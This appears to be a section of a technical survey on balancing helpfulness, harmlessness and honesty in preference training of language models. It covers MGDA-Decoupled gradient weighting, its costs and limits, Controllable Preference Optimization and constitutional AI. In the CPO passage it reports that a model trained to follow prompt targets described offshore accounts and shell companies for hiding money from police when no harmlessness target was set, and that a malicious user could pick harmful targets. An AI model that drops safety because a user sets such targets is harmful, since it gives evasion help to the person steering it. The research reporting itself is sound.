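### Favouring the objective that lags behind

RACO starts from weights that the developer chooses, whereas MGDA-Decoupled (Vári-Kakas et al., April 2026) computes its own weights at every step. It draws a batch of pairs for each objective, computes the DPO loss and its gradient, and divides each gradient by its loss. It then finds the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the weighted sum of the divided gradients as short as possible, and applies these weights to the original gradients.

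The method gives a large weight to an objective with a high loss and a small gradient, because this combination suggests that the objective needs much more training. Suppose the helpfulness loss is 0.6, the harmlessness loss is 0.3, and both gradients have a length of 0.6. Dividing each gradient by its loss gives lengths of 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. If the angle between the gradients is 120 degrees, the method gives helpfulness a weight of 0.71 and harmlessness a weight of 0.29.

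Vári-Kakas and colleagues say that methods in this family find a direction that improves all objectives at once. The original version, MGDA, does this, but MGDA-Decoupled doesn't guarantee it, because it calculates the weights for one set of gradients and applies them to another. When two gradients are 120 degrees apart, half of each objective's contribution works against the other. In the example, harmlessness gains 0.29 from its own gradient and loses 0.36 to the helpfulness gradient, so it gets slightly worse. Equal weights would have improved both objectives.

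Noisy labels could also distort the method's weights, because it assumes that every loss can approach zero. When label errors keep an objective's loss high, its true gradient still shrinks as the model learns, so the method may keep giving that objective a large weight. AutoMixAlign reduces this problem by subtracting a specialist's loss.

The measured gains are small. With a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, MGDA-Decoupled raised the win rate minus the loss rate by 2.3 points over the starting model, and it was the only method tested that improved overall quality by a statistically significant amount. With a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, it gained 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for a version that divides each gradient by its length. All the trained versions of the Qwen model improved significantly, including the one with equal weights.

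Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains on objectives that conflict more, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but they didn't test these. They also point out that DPO's pull towards the reference model can make the gradients look more alike than the objectives are. They needed a fairly strong pull, with β at 0.5, to keep training stable.

Both methods need a gradient for every objective at every step. For an 8-billion-parameter model, storing four gradients at two bytes per number takes 64 gigabytes. Finding the weights adds little computation with four objectives, but this computation grows with the square of the number of objectives.

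Like merging, these methods need labels for every objective, and they can miss a bias that the labels share. If the helpfulness and honesty labels both favour confident mistakes, their gradients point in similar directions on those pairs, so a method that only corrects conflicts between gradients leaves the bias in place.

### Putting the balance or the principles into words

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) puts target ratings from 1 to 5 in the prompt, such as 5 for helpfulness, to tell the model which balance to follow, much as Lee and colleagues did with percentages. Guo and colleagues first trained the model on example answers labelled with their ratings, then used DPO to favour answers that matched the targets and scored well on the other objectives. When asked how to hide money from the police, the model listed offshore accounts and shell companies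 if the targets covered only helpfulness and honesty. Adding a target of 5 for harmlessness produced legal advice on managing wealth. With the matching target set for each test, the model averaged 7.69 out of 10 across tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 6.38 for ordinary DPO. With the same target for all three tests, the average was between 5.92 and 6.71, so much of the gain depends on choosing the right target for each prompt. Guo and colleagues warn that a malicious user could choose a harmful one. The method makes the balance less fixed, but it needs ratings for every objective and learns any biases in them.

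Training on written principles reduces the need for human labels. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its own answers according to principles such as avoiding harmful advice. An AI labeller also uses principles to compare pairs of answers for harmlessness, and developers combine these labels with human labels for helpfulness. Developers can add an objective by writing a new principle and running another round of AI labelling, without new annotators. The principles can also state which objective comes first in a given situation, which a single dataset weight cannot do. But the AI labeller has to interpret the principles, and its biases affect every label. For example, rules to be helpful and to avoid harm both apply to the request about igniting pyrogen, and unless developers specify how to handle such cases, the result depends on the labeller's judgement.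 Developers then train the model on the labels with the usual preference methods, which still learn only from answers that people or models have written.
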